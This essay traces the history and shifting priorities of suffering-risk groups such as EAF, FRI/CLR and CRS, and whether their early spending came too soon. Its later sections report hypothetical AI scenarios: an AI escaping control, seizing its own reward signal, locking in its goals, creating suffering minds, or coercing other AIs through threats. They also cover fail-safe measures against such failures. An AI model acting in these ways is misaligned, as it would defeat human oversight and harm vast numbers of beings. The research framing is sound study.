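# How suffering-risk organizations changed their priorities, and whether it shows they acted too early

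## What are suffering risks, and what would it mean to act on them too early?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything so far. Since about 2013, a few small organizations have tried to make such events less likely. They began with public outreach and research on what could go wrong. Around 2018 to 2020, the largest of them turned to different work, and by 2025 it had shifted again. A donor could reasonably ask whether the early money was spent too soon or, as a separate question, whether it was spent on the wrong things.

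### What an s-risk is

Nobody can point to an s-risk that has come true, so introductions to the subject rely on fictional cases. Max Daniel took one from the television series *Black Mirror* for a talk to effective altruists (people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good). The Center on Long-Term Risk published the talk as *S-risks* (2017). In the story, a copy of a human mind named Greta runs on a gadget and refuses to do her job, which is to control her owner's smart home. An operator named Matt then speeds up her time, so that she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

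The suffering of a vast population in Greta's position would be an s-risk, but Daniel said that hers alone is not. Matt makes Greta suffer to get a working butler, not because he particularly wants her to suffer. Daniel thought most of the danger came from cases like this, where nobody values the suffering for its own sake, and he gave wars and factory farming as precedents.

The definition of a suffering risk depends on how badly each victim suffers and how many victims there are. Daniel put the severity at roughly the level of factory farming and the number of victims far higher than in factory farming. Farming already killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

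In the talk, Daniel compared an s-risk with all the suffering on Earth so far, but a note now at the top of the published text compares it with expected future suffering. The newer definition can be harder to meet because, if the future is enormous, a disaster could cause far more suffering than all of history and still account for a small part of the suffering to come. The older definition is simpler and is enough for following what the groups did.

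DiGiovanni gives three premises for prioritizing suffering risks. First, most of the beings who matter will live in the long-term future, and people today can predictably affect how they fare. Second, preventing intense suffering is among the most important moral tasks. Third, the best way to do this is to focus on preventing the worst plausible outcomes rather than removing the remaining suffering from futures that are mostly fine.

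The middle premise is easiest to accept for people with suffering-focused views, which give special or overriding moral weight to reducing suffering. On some of these views, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. On others, no amount of good can outweigh the worst kinds of suffering. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering on one scale, may well accept that s-risks are terrible and still prefer to work on human survival if s-risks are improbable enough. How improbable they are is unsettled. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks were not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni is more guarded, and writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

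### The organizations

The history of these organizations starts with GBS Switzerland, an association in Basel that was the local chapter of the German foundation gbs. Its published accounts go back to 2013. It shared projects and staff costs with a sister association, Effective Altruism Switzerland. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and the sister association dissolved a month later.

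These organizations were small. The two associations allocated about 795,000 Swiss francs in 2014, and together with EAF they spent about 1.12 million in 2015. In both years, they passed well over 60% of that on to other charities. They spent only about 300,000 francs on their own projects in 2014 and about 391,000 in 2015.

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), the research branch of the family, began in July 2013 with no budget. Volunteers did all the work that year, and expenses in 2014 were 28,422 US dollars, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. FRI took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. GBS Switzerland and its sister association were still carrying out FRI's activities in 2015, so EAF and CLR are simplifying when they describe the institute as an EAF project from the beginning.

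The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) moved its operations into an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. Its former parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024, according to the foundation's own notice, and ceased operations in 2025. CLR's *Team* page listed nine staff, four research affiliates and six trustees in November 2026.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is the youngest of these organizations. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. Its first fundraising appeal, *2020 End-of-Year Fundraiser* (2020), described a small organization on a very limited budget. CRS has stayed small, with seven people, some of them part-time or consultants, and two advisers listed on its *Team* page. Vinding is one of the seven, but he decided to leave in 2026 to do independent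 research, as he explains in *About*.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours names CLR and CRS as the key organizations on s-risks. Baumann sits on CLR's board of trustees, and the essayist Brian Tomasik advises both groups, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Spending now or saving for later

A charity can spend its money this year or keep it. In a podcast interview published by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*, the Oxford economics researcher Philip Trammell argues for keeping it. Money invested at 7% a year, the US stock market's average over the past century, doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Knowledge grows too. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for bed nets against malaria, because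 the nets did not exist and nobody knew about germs. It would also be quite a coincidence if donations happened to do the most good right now.

The interview goes through the objections to waiting. A war or a financial collapse could wipe out the fund. Later trustees could drift from its purpose, or stay faithful to a purpose that turns out to be a moral mistake. Humanity could destroy itself before anyone spends the money. For s-risks, the strongest objection is that the chance to act may pass. DiGiovanni describes "persistent states", conditions of the world that last for a very long time or forever once they set in. An AI system could bring one about by outcompeting its rivals and securing its own goals against change. If those goals permit mass suffering, a foundation that has been investing since 2013 would no longer be able to use its money to prevent it.

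In this debate, "patient" people expect no critical junctures this century, while "urgent" people expect some within the next few decades. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that this difference doesn't mean the patient should save and the urgent should spend. Spending on research, training or community building can also be a form of investment, because donors hope it will later produce more people, more money or better ideas. A patient donor might therefore spend a lot now on slow projects such as better voting systems, while an urgent one might keep some money in reserve. The essay tentatively advised both groups to spend.

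A reader commented that such an investment succeeds only if the people and money it eventually produces still serve the donor's goals, and the essay's author replied that this condition might be hard to meet. It could be even harder for a suffering-focused donor. A recruit who comes to care about the future in general, and then works on preventing pandemics, may do a great deal of good without making s-risks any less likely.

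Whether work is too early also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives reasons for working both early and late. People see a problem more clearly as it gets close, which favours leaving detailed work until late. But a field is easiest to steer when it is young, and it can't grow until someone starts it, which favours doing some work early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a similar trade-off if AI doesn't automate its own research until 2045. People working on AI safety would have two more decades to gain understanding and gather money, but a more crowded field might leave them fewer good ways to spend it.

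Some people who work on s-risks have recommended saving. An article from the Center for Reducing Suffering calls it a "particularly robust strategy" because better opportunities may turn up. *Thoughts on patient philanthropy* (Baumann, 2020) was more cautious about the returns. Safe interest rates were then very low, so a patient donor had to hold risky assets such as shares. A donor who dislikes risk should value those assets at the guaranteed return they would accept instead, which is lower than the average return. Baumann still thought patience suited people who mainly want to reduce suffering, since few direct interventions against s-risks looked highly urgent. He recommended investing both by putting money in the markets and by paying for movement-building and research into priorities.

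A group can spend some of its money now and save the rest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), by two CLR researchers, models how fast funders should spend on making advanced AI go well. It tentatively concludes that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, and it puts the actual rate at 3% at most. On this view, acting "too early" means spending at too high a rate, which a group could do even if it was right to spend something.

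If FRI had invested its 2014 budget of $28,422 in shares and earned 7% a year, it would have had about $42,700 by 2020. That is about 50% more, far short of a thousandfold increase, so six years of compound interest cannot justify waiting on its own. The case for waiting depends on whether the work available in 2020 was much better than the work available in 2014, and whether FRI would have found that out without spending the money.

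### Three ways for money to go wrong

People often say money was spent "too early" when they have a general feeling that it did not achieve much. The phrase can express at least three separate judgments, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Suppose a town below an old dam raises 10,000 francs for flood protection.

In one version, the committee spends the 10,000 francs on a flood-awareness concert, even though everyone on the committee knows the sluice gate is jammed. Repairing the gate would have cost the same amount. This is misdirected spending, because a better option was available at the time. Saving the money would not have solved the problem, because the gate needed repair that spring.

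In another version, the committee buys sandbags even though its engineers have said the dam will hold for at least eight years. Eight years later, the sacks have rotted. At 5% interest, the money would have grown to nearly 14,800 francs, enough for new sandbags and a pump. This is premature spending because, although sandbags were a sensible thing to buy, the money would have done more good if the committee had kept it and used it later.

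The committee might instead pay for a test bore to find out whether concrete could seal a leak under the dam. The geologist gives the seal a 60% chance of working, and no other use of the money looks nearly as good, then or later. The drill hits loose gravel, which rules out the plan. The bet was still reasonable, because a committee that took bets of this sort would do better over time than one that refused them all.

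An action can be too early in hindsight and still have been reasonable at the time. If the engineers in the sandbag story had said that a flood could come in any year, buying the sacks would have been a fair decision, even though they rotted unused and the money would have done more good later. A claim that someone acted too early therefore needs to specify whether it means that waiting would have turned out better, or that the people in charge could have known this at the time, since only the second meaning criticizes their judgment.

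### The inference under test

All three committees give up on what they paid for and look for something else, so someone who sees only the change of plan cannot tell which town it happened in. The same difficulty arises when someone infers that a group acted too early because it changed its priorities, which they do roughly as follows. The group spends its first years on one kind of work, then drops it for something it considers better. If it had saved the money, it could have put all of it into the better work, so perhaps it should have waited.

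To judge whether that holds for the s-risk groups, we need to know what they did in their early years and why they stopped. They may have learned something, the world may have changed, or there may have been a more ordinary reason, such as staff leaving. We also need to know how much of their own programme spending and people's time went into the abandoned work, and what ideas, trained people and organizations remained after it ended.

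## What did the first suffering-focused groups do?

In their first years, GBS Switzerland and its successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), campaigned for animals, raised money for other charities and built up an effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. Most of this work was not directly connected to s-risks. Under its charter, EAF exists to improve the lives of as many sentient beings as possible, and its fields include poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies, so people mainly worried about astronomical suffering could work there alongside people who wanted to fund deworming. FRI studied the far future, including AI, but accounted for only a small part of the groups' spending in 2014 and 2015. In 2016, EAF allocated about half of its unrestricted donations to FRI, more than to any other project.

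### Ballots for animals

Sentience Politics was the animal project. It described itself on its 2016 conference website as an "anti-speciesist political think-tank" (Torges, 2016). Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* gives 2014 as the launch year, but GBS Switzerland's accounts show that about a quarter of its 2013 spending went to a project called Sentience Politics.

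The project's main tool was the Swiss popular initiative, which lets citizens put a proposal to a public vote if they collect enough signatures. Over about three years, Sentience Politics launched five initiatives and two other campaigns. The early initiatives proposed more vegetarian and vegan menus in public canteens. *Effective Altruism*, published in 2014 by the project's parent foundation in Germany, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, argued that livestock farming was one of the biggest sources of suffering on the planet and that changing what people eat takes comparatively little effort. A ballot also attracts press coverage, and a single political decision can change the menu for everyone who eats in a city's canteens.

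In 2016, Sentience Politics filed an initiative for vegan options in Lucerne and another for fundamental rights for primates in Basel. Few non-human primates live in Basel, so most of the benefit would have had to come from the precedent and the public argument. By the end of the year, Sentience Politics was also collecting signatures for a petition in a Berlin district and preparing a national initiative against factory farming. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Our plans for 2017* describes these plans.

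Alongside the ballots, Sentience Politics worked on policy papers and research. It was writing a paper on artificial intelligence and ran research on the suffering of wild animals. Its new research network attracted 200 young researchers within a few weeks. Its two-day conference in Berlin in May 2016 drew more than 300 people and 25 speakers to discuss effective ways of reducing suffering. Oscar Horta, a co-founder of the charity Animal Ethics, spoke about intervening in nature to help wild animals. Torges (2016) announced a talk for the next day on farm animals, including fish.

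Around the turn of the year, Sentience Politics argued that animal advocates should focus on antispeciesism rather than veganism, as the *EA Newsletter* (2017) reported. The difference matters for the long term because giving up meat spares some farm animals, while someone who stops caring about species boundaries might also care about wild animals and, perhaps, about minds that don't exist yet. This is the clearest route from the animal work to s-risks, though it is a long one, and work on canteen menus contributes to it only indirectly.

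### Donations from poker players

Poker professional Liv Boeree and some fellow players had begun to wonder what they were contributing to the world besides winning money. Mutual friends introduced her to Adriano Mannino, a philosopher and co-founder of EAF, and she had dinner with him in Switzerland. "They completely sold me," she said in a radio report carried by WFAE (2014). With a few others, they launched Raising for Effective Giving (REG) at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas in July 2014. About 50 professionals joined in the first months, and players wore the REG patch on their sleeves at tournaments.

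REG asked poker players to give a significant part of their winnings to the most cost-effective charities. Good poker players choose bets by their expected value, the average result if they made the same bet many times. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung thought players could apply this skill to giving, to maximize the good done per euro. REG was a "meta" charity, which spent its own money persuading people to give to other charities. Its success therefore depended on how much it raised for each franc it spent, and on where the donations went.

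Between January and September 2016, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) raised $586,400 for other organizations. Work on global poverty received most of this ($409,550), followed by animal activism ($90,200), AI safety ($82,450) and outreach for effective altruism ($4,200). About 14% went to AI safety, which is a broader aim than preventing s-risks. According to the *EA Newsletter*, a separate matching drive by the players Dan Smith and Martin Crowley raised $1.7 million, most of it for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates anti-poverty programmes.

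For 2017, EAF wanted REG to raise more than half a million euros, hold its own poker tournament and try the same approach with financial traders. A donor who gave through REG to fight malaria would have had no reason to feel misled, because the money was used as REG had said it would be.

### Talks, groups and conferences

The movement-building work began with students. In 2014, local groups in Basel, Bern and St. Gallen together held 40 talks and meetups. GBS Switzerland ran six networking meetups and two three-day camps, published around 70 blog posts, and followed up individually with people who showed an interest in effective altruism. It also helped organize a larger conference, Denkfest.

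By 2016, EAF had moved its headquarters to Berlin. In October, it held EAGxBerlin, a conference for more than 250 people and the largest on effective altruism in continental Europe. Newspapers and broadcasters such as the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and 3sat covered the movement that year. EAF also gave free career advice and advised donors. Through its tax service, donors could give to foreign charities and claim a deduction at home. EAF estimated that this saved donors a six-figure sum each year, which they often donated as well.

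The Giordano Bruno Stiftung argued for funding offices and salaries rather than direct aid. For 200 euros, a donor could protect several hundred children from worm diseases. The same money could instead help a good organization hire someone who might work on the political causes of suffering and persuade many others to donate. The foundation called the second kind of gift a "meta-donation".

The foundation's appeal to newcomers relied on the philosopher Peter Singer's story of a child drowning in a pond. Most people would save the child even if it ruined a 500-euro suit, so, the argument goes, they should also be willing to give 500 euros to save a child far away. None of the organizations the foundation then recommended worked on s-risks. They were GiveWell, four poverty and health charities, and Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates those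 fighting poverty.

### One per cent of Zurich's budget

In 2016, EAF also launched and filed an initiative to have the city of Zurich give 1% of its budget to highly effective aid organizations and choose projects that independent research had found cost-effective. The initiative put particular weight on randomized trials, in which researchers assign some people or villages to a programme by chance and compare them with the rest.

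The potential proceeds explain why a small foundation tried this. The *EA Newsletter* put them at $90 million a year, while EAF expected to spend only about a million Swiss francs on all its work in 2017. Even a modest chance of success could seem worth pursuing to someone who wanted more money for effective aid.

EAF also hoped the campaign would bring publicity and new supporters, but the direct beneficiaries would have been people in poor countries. EAF had planned a policy paper as the political basis for the initiative, but the paper was still unfinished at the end of 2016, after the signatures had been filed. EAF blamed the delay on spreading its resources over too many projects.

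### Why recruit people before choosing the work?

For people worried about the far future, the case for this outreach rested on moral advocacy and movement building, which are easily confused. Moral advocacy means trying to change people's values, for example by persuading them that animal suffering matters. Movement building means providing services to a community, such as conferences and career advice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* distinguishes the two but recommends doing them together. The Swiss groups did so, often with the same staff and at the same events.

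Brian Tomasik, who helped to found FRI, had argued in an essay on 6 April 2013 that spreading values is often more important than preventing human extinction. The essay is listed in Pablo's (2022) EA Forum entry on moral advocacy. For example, if 5,000 people hold an unusual value and a small organization persuades 50 more, the number of supporters rises by 1%. The same organization could hardly hope to change the chance of human extinction by 1%, because extinction depends on governments, wars and technologies far beyond its reach, and nearly everyone already wants to prevent it. If the far future depends both on whether humanity survives and on what the survivors value, a small group can have more influence on the values.

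The calculation's obvious weak point is its assumption that some of the 50 extra supporters will still make a difference when someone settles the long-term future, perhaps decades or centuries later. Their values might fade, or larger forces might outweigh their influence. Tomasik accepted that this was likely, but he thought there was some chance that a future power would lock in its values, in which case it would matter a great deal who had held which values beforehand.

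Tomasik gives a further argument in *The Case for Promoting Suffering-Focused Ethics*, an essay that discusses events of mid-2015 and includes later additions. Someone who campaigns on a particular policy, such as climate change, may later learn that the policy makes suffering worse, which would make the campaign worse than useless. People persuaded to care about extreme suffering are "a more flexible resource", because they can change projects when better information arrives. Future generations will also understand their own problems better than anyone can today. On this view, ignorance about how to prevent s-risks was a reason to start recruiting at once, though outreach would help only if enough of the people recruited chose to work on suffering.

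### Doubts at the time

Tomasik wanted research to come before most activism. In *My Donations Past and Present*, in 2014, he advised people who want to reduce suffering to "take a step back" and study the basic questions for several years before focusing too much on concrete projects. He had already left a job at Microsoft to do research full-time, which Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates to October 2013.

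Tomasik donated to Vegan Outreach, which promotes vegetarian eating, and then to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. Around 2010, he began to worry that MIRI's efforts to prevent extinction might do more harm than good, and he switched back to Vegan Outreach. By 2014, he thought MIRI was probably very beneficial.

He had become less sure about vegetarian campaigns. They teach people that animal suffering matters, but new vegetarians often become keen on preserving wilderness, where he believed animals suffer on a vast scale. He still thought the campaigns did more good than harm, but he was very uncertain. If a careful donor could change their mind about whether a charity helped or harmed, there was a fair case for learning more before funding a large campaign.

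Tomasik had also considered saving the money. From 2009 to 2013, Microsoft matched its employees' gifts to charity up to $12,000 a year, and Tomasik says this was his main reason for donating each year instead of waiting for better opportunities. A match doubles a gift immediately, while invested money takes years to double. So at least one person central to the early work had thought about timing and had a sensible reason not to wait.

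Another doubt was that wider compassion could, on its own, increase suffering, as Tomasik warned in *The Case for Promoting Suffering-Focused Ethics*. People who care about wild animals usually want to protect their habitats. People who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible, which would raise the risk of creating miserable ones too. This objection applies to much of what GBS Switzerland and EAF were doing. The story of the drowning child gives people a reason to donate to poverty charities, but no reason to think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Someone recruited that way might later work on s-risks, or might reasonably do something else.

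People with other values could also object. On 13 June 2013, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, published "Against moral advocacy," a reply to Tomasik. Tomasik came to accept that groups pushing rival values can waste effort they could have put into projects they all want. He still thought some advocacy was fair, since most other activists were promoting their own ideals too.

It was also unclear how much the groups would gain from hurrying. Some effective altruists reasoned that if one committed altruist takes two years to produce another, starting two years earlier doubles the size of the eventual movement. Tomasik disputed this in a 2013 essay, which *Brian Tomasik on charity* (Grilo, 2024) summarizes. He argued that movements eventually run out of people to persuade. If only 1,000 people in a region would ever join, a movement that starts two years earlier reaches that limit about two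 years sooner, which is worth something but far less than a doubling. He allowed that the doubling argument might be roughly right if artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what humans can, arrives before the movement's growth levels off.

By September 2015, Tomasik had spent a year and a half using free Google advertising for several organizations. The adverts brought many visitors to their websites but no major donors or promising future employees. He suspected that the best people clustered in close social circles, where personal contact worked better. EAF was using camps, meetups and one-to-one conversations as well as publicity aimed at everybody. Tomasik's results favour the more personal methods, but they are only one person's experience with one kind of advertising.

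### Doubling in a year

In 2016, EAF grew from the equivalent of about 12.5 full-time employees to 25. It also began working on three new continents, partly through the international expansion of Sentience Politics. Its leadership changed at the end of the year, and Mannino resigned from the board to work on his own projects. EAF later concluded that parts of the organization had grown too fast.

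The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) recognized some of its problems at the time. In its plans for 2017, it admitted that it had lacked the resources to define its goals fully and measure progress systematically. Its donation advice had been delayed for a long time, and the Berlin petition had started several months late because nobody was clearly responsible for the decisions. EAF knew how many people came to its conferences and how much money it raised, but it had much less evidence about whether a conference in Berlin or a ballot in Basel made anyone more likely to work on preventing extreme suffering in the future.

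## What did their researchers first fear from AI?

While most of EAF's staff campaigned and raised money, a few researchers at FRI studied how AI could cause vast suffering in the future. Tomasik had begun this work before the institute existed. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he worried mainly about space colonization, which he thought had about a 70% chance of causing more suffering than it prevented. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured much more could run vastly more minds on computers, and total suffering would grow unless very few of those minds suffered.

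Tomasik turned to AI itself in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), which the Center on Long-Term Risk still publishes. He kept revising both essays until 2019, so some passages may have been written after the original publication dates. Two later FRI texts have firmer dates. They are Gloor's report *Suffering-focused AI safety* (June 2016) and Sotala and Gloor's journal article *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017).

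### Suffering as a by-product

The scenario these researchers described most fully starts with an AI that escapes human control and has a goal unrelated to anyone's feelings. The standard example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Nearly any such goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so the AI expands into space. It then needs workers to run its factories and scientists to solve technical problems, and it may create minds for these jobs.

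Pain steers animals away from damage. Sotala and Gloor reasoned that because evolution produced pain, it may be the simplest way to get that behaviour, so an AI might build workers that feel it. Sotala and Gloor used Tomasik's term for such minds, "suffering subroutines" (a subroutine is a part of a program that does one job). An AI with no goal of avoiding suffering would create them for even a slight gain in efficiency. These workers might also have little joy to make up for the pain. One psychological theory holds that joy helps an animal build skills and friendships for later, and an AI trying to keep control of its workers might gain little from that.

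Simulations are the other main by-product. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to study their psychology, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life many times to estimate how common alien civilizations are. If the simulated creatures are conscious, each run would make them suffer from hunger, disease and predation, as wild animals do.

Tomasik raised a good objection to part of this. Once a paperclip factory is running, simple machines can do nearly all the work, with few accidents and without intelligent, conscious workers. Most of a paperclip maximizer's machines might therefore feel nothing. He expected the AI to keep some minds for research and for planning against alien invasion, but far fewer than if suffering workers filled the galaxy.

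Gloor drew an odd conclusion from a related idea, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. A paperclip maximizer always has a use for another tonne of steel, so every simulation it runs costs it paperclips. Now imagine an AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip. It can do that cheaply and has a galaxy's worth of resources left over for studying possible threats, which could mean far more simulations. The AI with the modest goal might therefore cause more suffering. (Gloor added that it might also be easier to bargain with.)

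This affected which research looked useful. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and a clever enough system might seize control of its own reward signal. Its goal would then be easy to satisfy, much like the paperclip protector's. After the successes of the AI company DeepMind, Gloor thought the first superintelligence might well be a reinforcement learner, so he found safety work on such systems especially promising.

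FRI's researchers knew that all of this was speculative. David Althaus and Gloor answered in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that only one of the many scenarios has to come true. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance of at least one. But FRI's scenarios are not independent, because most of them require that digital minds can suffer. If there is only an even chance of that, the chance that at least one of these digital scenarios comes true cannot exceed 50%, however many there are.

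### Would people do any better?

Tomasik was not sure that keeping AI under human control would reduce suffering, even if an uncontrolled AI could cause so much of it. In the 2014 essay, he listed what each kind of future might contain and scored every item in arbitrary units that he said he had made up, with negative numbers for suffering.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
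| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and simulations for science | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects most humans would think crazy | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations people value for themselves, such as violent games | not scored | −100 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | not scored | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe | −100 | −70 |
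| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

These sums, which Tomasik did not do himself, make the human-inspired future look slightly worse, but elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that a first guess might favour it. He may have changed some figures later. The gap is tiny compared with what he called the "huge error bars", and the exercise mostly shows that he could not tell which future was worse.

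He therefore gave the question 10 out of 10 in a list of research priorities and thought it might take five to ten years to answer. His median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away, and he would have been surprised to see it within 50. That estimate now looks too long, but given what he believed, it made sense to start slowly on the most basic question.

Sadists account for only 15 of the 278 units of suffering in the table's human-inspired column, but FRI's researchers still took malice seriously. Gloor imagined religious fundamentalists building an AI to punish sinners. He also imagined builders giving everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of the owners enjoying hurting others. In both cases the AI does what its makers intended, so solving the technical problem of getting it to do so would not prevent the suffering.

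Sotala and Gloor added historical evidence. Roman crowds watched gladiators die, and many people today still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a society could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to torture them. Players could also fill vast online games with conscious characters and kill them by the thousand. These players may not care whether the characters feel anything, which makes this case closer to factory farming than to sadism.

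Sotala and Gloor also reported an opposing argument by the writer Ben West, that people who support cruel practices are usually "not evil, just lazy". He argued that they buy factory-farmed meat because it is cheap and would switch to meat grown from cells if it cost less. This is a fair reason to expect less deliberate cruelty, but not to expect less cruelty where the efficient method is cruel. FRI's successors returned to the subject of malice after 2020.

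### Near misses

Someone who tries to build a kind AI and almost succeeds could do more harm than someone who builds an indifferent one. Suppose designers want an AI to fill the galaxy with happy simulated people. To save computing power, the AI leaves some detail out of the simulation. The simulated people go mad or find their surroundings unbearable, but the AI keeps making more of them because it is succeeding by its own standard. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create anything so like a person.

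Tomasik gave this example and thought the danger might be greatest when researchers know enough to aim an AI roughly at human values but not enough to stay in control of it. If they have made no progress, the AI's goals have little to do with people, and if they have fully succeeded, they can notice the mistake and correct it.

Sotala and Gloor imagined an AI that has a complete description of human values and tries to maximize them. An error as small as one reversed sign in its program would make it minimize them instead. They suggested a remedy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, who proposed never giving an AI such a description. An AI without the information to recognize the worst possible worlds could not aim for them by accident.

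An AI could also defend a great deal of suffering in the name of human values if it gave too much weight to some attitudes people have really held. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams, and they thought this mattered more than the pain. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a later paper, makes a similar case against treating AI aligned with today's values as morally safe.

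FRI's researchers saw some value in ordinary AI safety research, although the risk of near misses gave suffering-focused donors a possible reason to avoid it. If partial progress on safety can be worse than none, that research might increase suffering. Tomasik thought controlled AI was more likely good than bad, and scored work on controlling AI at 4 out of 10. Sotala and Gloor recommended general alignment research because most people don't want astronomical suffering, and an AI that shared their values would try to prevent it.

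### Sorting the risks

Gloor's 2016 report grouped bad outcomes by how much control the builders kept: full control used for bad ends, near misses, and no control. DiGiovanni later sorted s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are unintended results of pursuing some large goal. Agential s-risks involve intelligent beings with great resources who harm others on purpose. Natural s-risks arise without anyone's intervention, like the suffering of wild animals on Earth.

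Most of FRI's early scenarios are incidental in this scheme, including the suffering workers and the badly made simulations. Those involving sadists, vengeful believers or anyone who carries out a threat of torture are agential. Tomasik had considered the natural kind when he asked whether humans might one day rescue suffering animals on other planets. He doubted it because nobody had found any such animals and people might be more eager to spread wildlife than to help it.

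The AI with the reversed sign is hard to classify as either accident or intent, because its makers meant no harm but the AI itself would pursue suffering as its goal. The distinction is still useful because accidental and intended suffering call for different measures. An AI that causes suffering incidentally would switch to a painless method if it took no more resources, but someone who wants a victim to suffer will not switch, however few resources the painless method takes.

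### Making failure less terrible

According to Gloor's report, a good future requires many things to go right. The right people must build the first superintelligence, work out which values it should have, find a way to give it those values, and avoid many technical errors that are hard to foresee. Other researchers were already trying to achieve this. Gloor proposed that FRI study what would happen if they failed and try to make that outcome less bad.

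He called such measures "fail-safe", meaning only that an AI that escaped control would cause less suffering than it would have without them. The simplest example is a backup goal. Designers give an AI an ambitious main goal, and if that goal fails a set of safety checks, a simpler and less ambitious one takes over. The AI might then do little good, but it would be less likely to fill galaxies with miserable creatures.

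Gloor suggested "dummy goals" for teams that don't worry about safety. Researchers often give experimental systems an arbitrary task to measure their progress. They could choose one that is easy to program and interesting to work on, and that would also lead to a tolerable world if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Another option was to find the type of AI whose failures would be worst and concentrate safety work there.

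This work appealed to researchers partly because nobody else was doing it and partly because few people could object to it. Someone who wants a flourishing galactic civilization and someone who only wants to prevent torture can both agree that a failed AI should not create torture. Avoiding one set of terrible futures also seemed easier than achieving a single excellent one.

Tomasik, who had supplied the central idea of Gloor's report, would have liked one version of it, in which AIs that escape control don't colonize space. But he thought anyone able to guarantee that could probably have kept the AI under control in the first place. He also suspected that many AI scientists would prefer that a runaway AI at least spread life and complexity.

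Sotala and Gloor warned that if there were several superintelligences, it would be risky to give one the backup goal of reducing suffering, even though that would be the obvious choice for someone at FRI. The others could create suffering, or threaten to, in order to make that AI do what they wanted.

FRI seems to have had more ideas than results here. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a follow-up to Gloor's proposal, described the field as mostly theoretical so far. The proposal's title also became more cautious, since the 2016 version said fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention" and Gloor's later version is only "in favor of" them.

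In the 2016 report, Gloor also admitted that FRI had not concentrated on fail-safe measures sooner because it had been "too focused" on whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. Tomasik had given that question the top score. Gloor now thought it might matter less, because AI safety covers so many kinds of work that FRI could look for the helpful ones without judging the whole field. So FRI had changed one of its main research questions within three years of its founding, well before the better-known turn to AI conflict.

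### Which programs can suffer?

Making an AI's failure less painful requires knowing which programs feel pain. On 20 July 2017, a month after Daniel's talk on s-risks to effective altruists in Boston, the consciousness researcher Mike Johnson published "Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach". Timelines records that he argued against FRI's "Type-A materialism", the view that explaining everything a mind does leaves nothing about its consciousness unexplained.

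Tomasik's essays show what that view can lead to. Some people doubt that a highly mathematical AI would be conscious. Tomasik replied that this "depends on how broadly we define consciousness and feelings". In his essay on space colonization, he gave perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in large parts of the physical universe, far beyond animals and computers.

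The most serious difficulty for FRI's early research is that its recommendations could depend on how broadly one chooses to define suffering, which affects whether the research could guide action at all. Suppose an engineer could choose between two fail-safe designs. One would run a trillion very simple learning programs if it escaped control, and the other would run a million minds much like ours. The first may be far worse if simple programs suffer even slightly, but otherwise the second is. Two people who both want to reduce suffering could therefore agree on every fact about the designs and still recommend opposite choices.

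Sotala and Gloor submitted their paper six weeks after Johnson's post. They did not cite him, but they called the requirements for consciousness and suffering a "major question mark" and hoped science could narrow it down. If suffering needs a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, suffering subroutines would be less common. Sotala and Gloor recommended research into the biology and algorithms behind suffering, but FRI did not make this a priority. The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2018 list six research areas for the institute, and none is about which systems are conscious.

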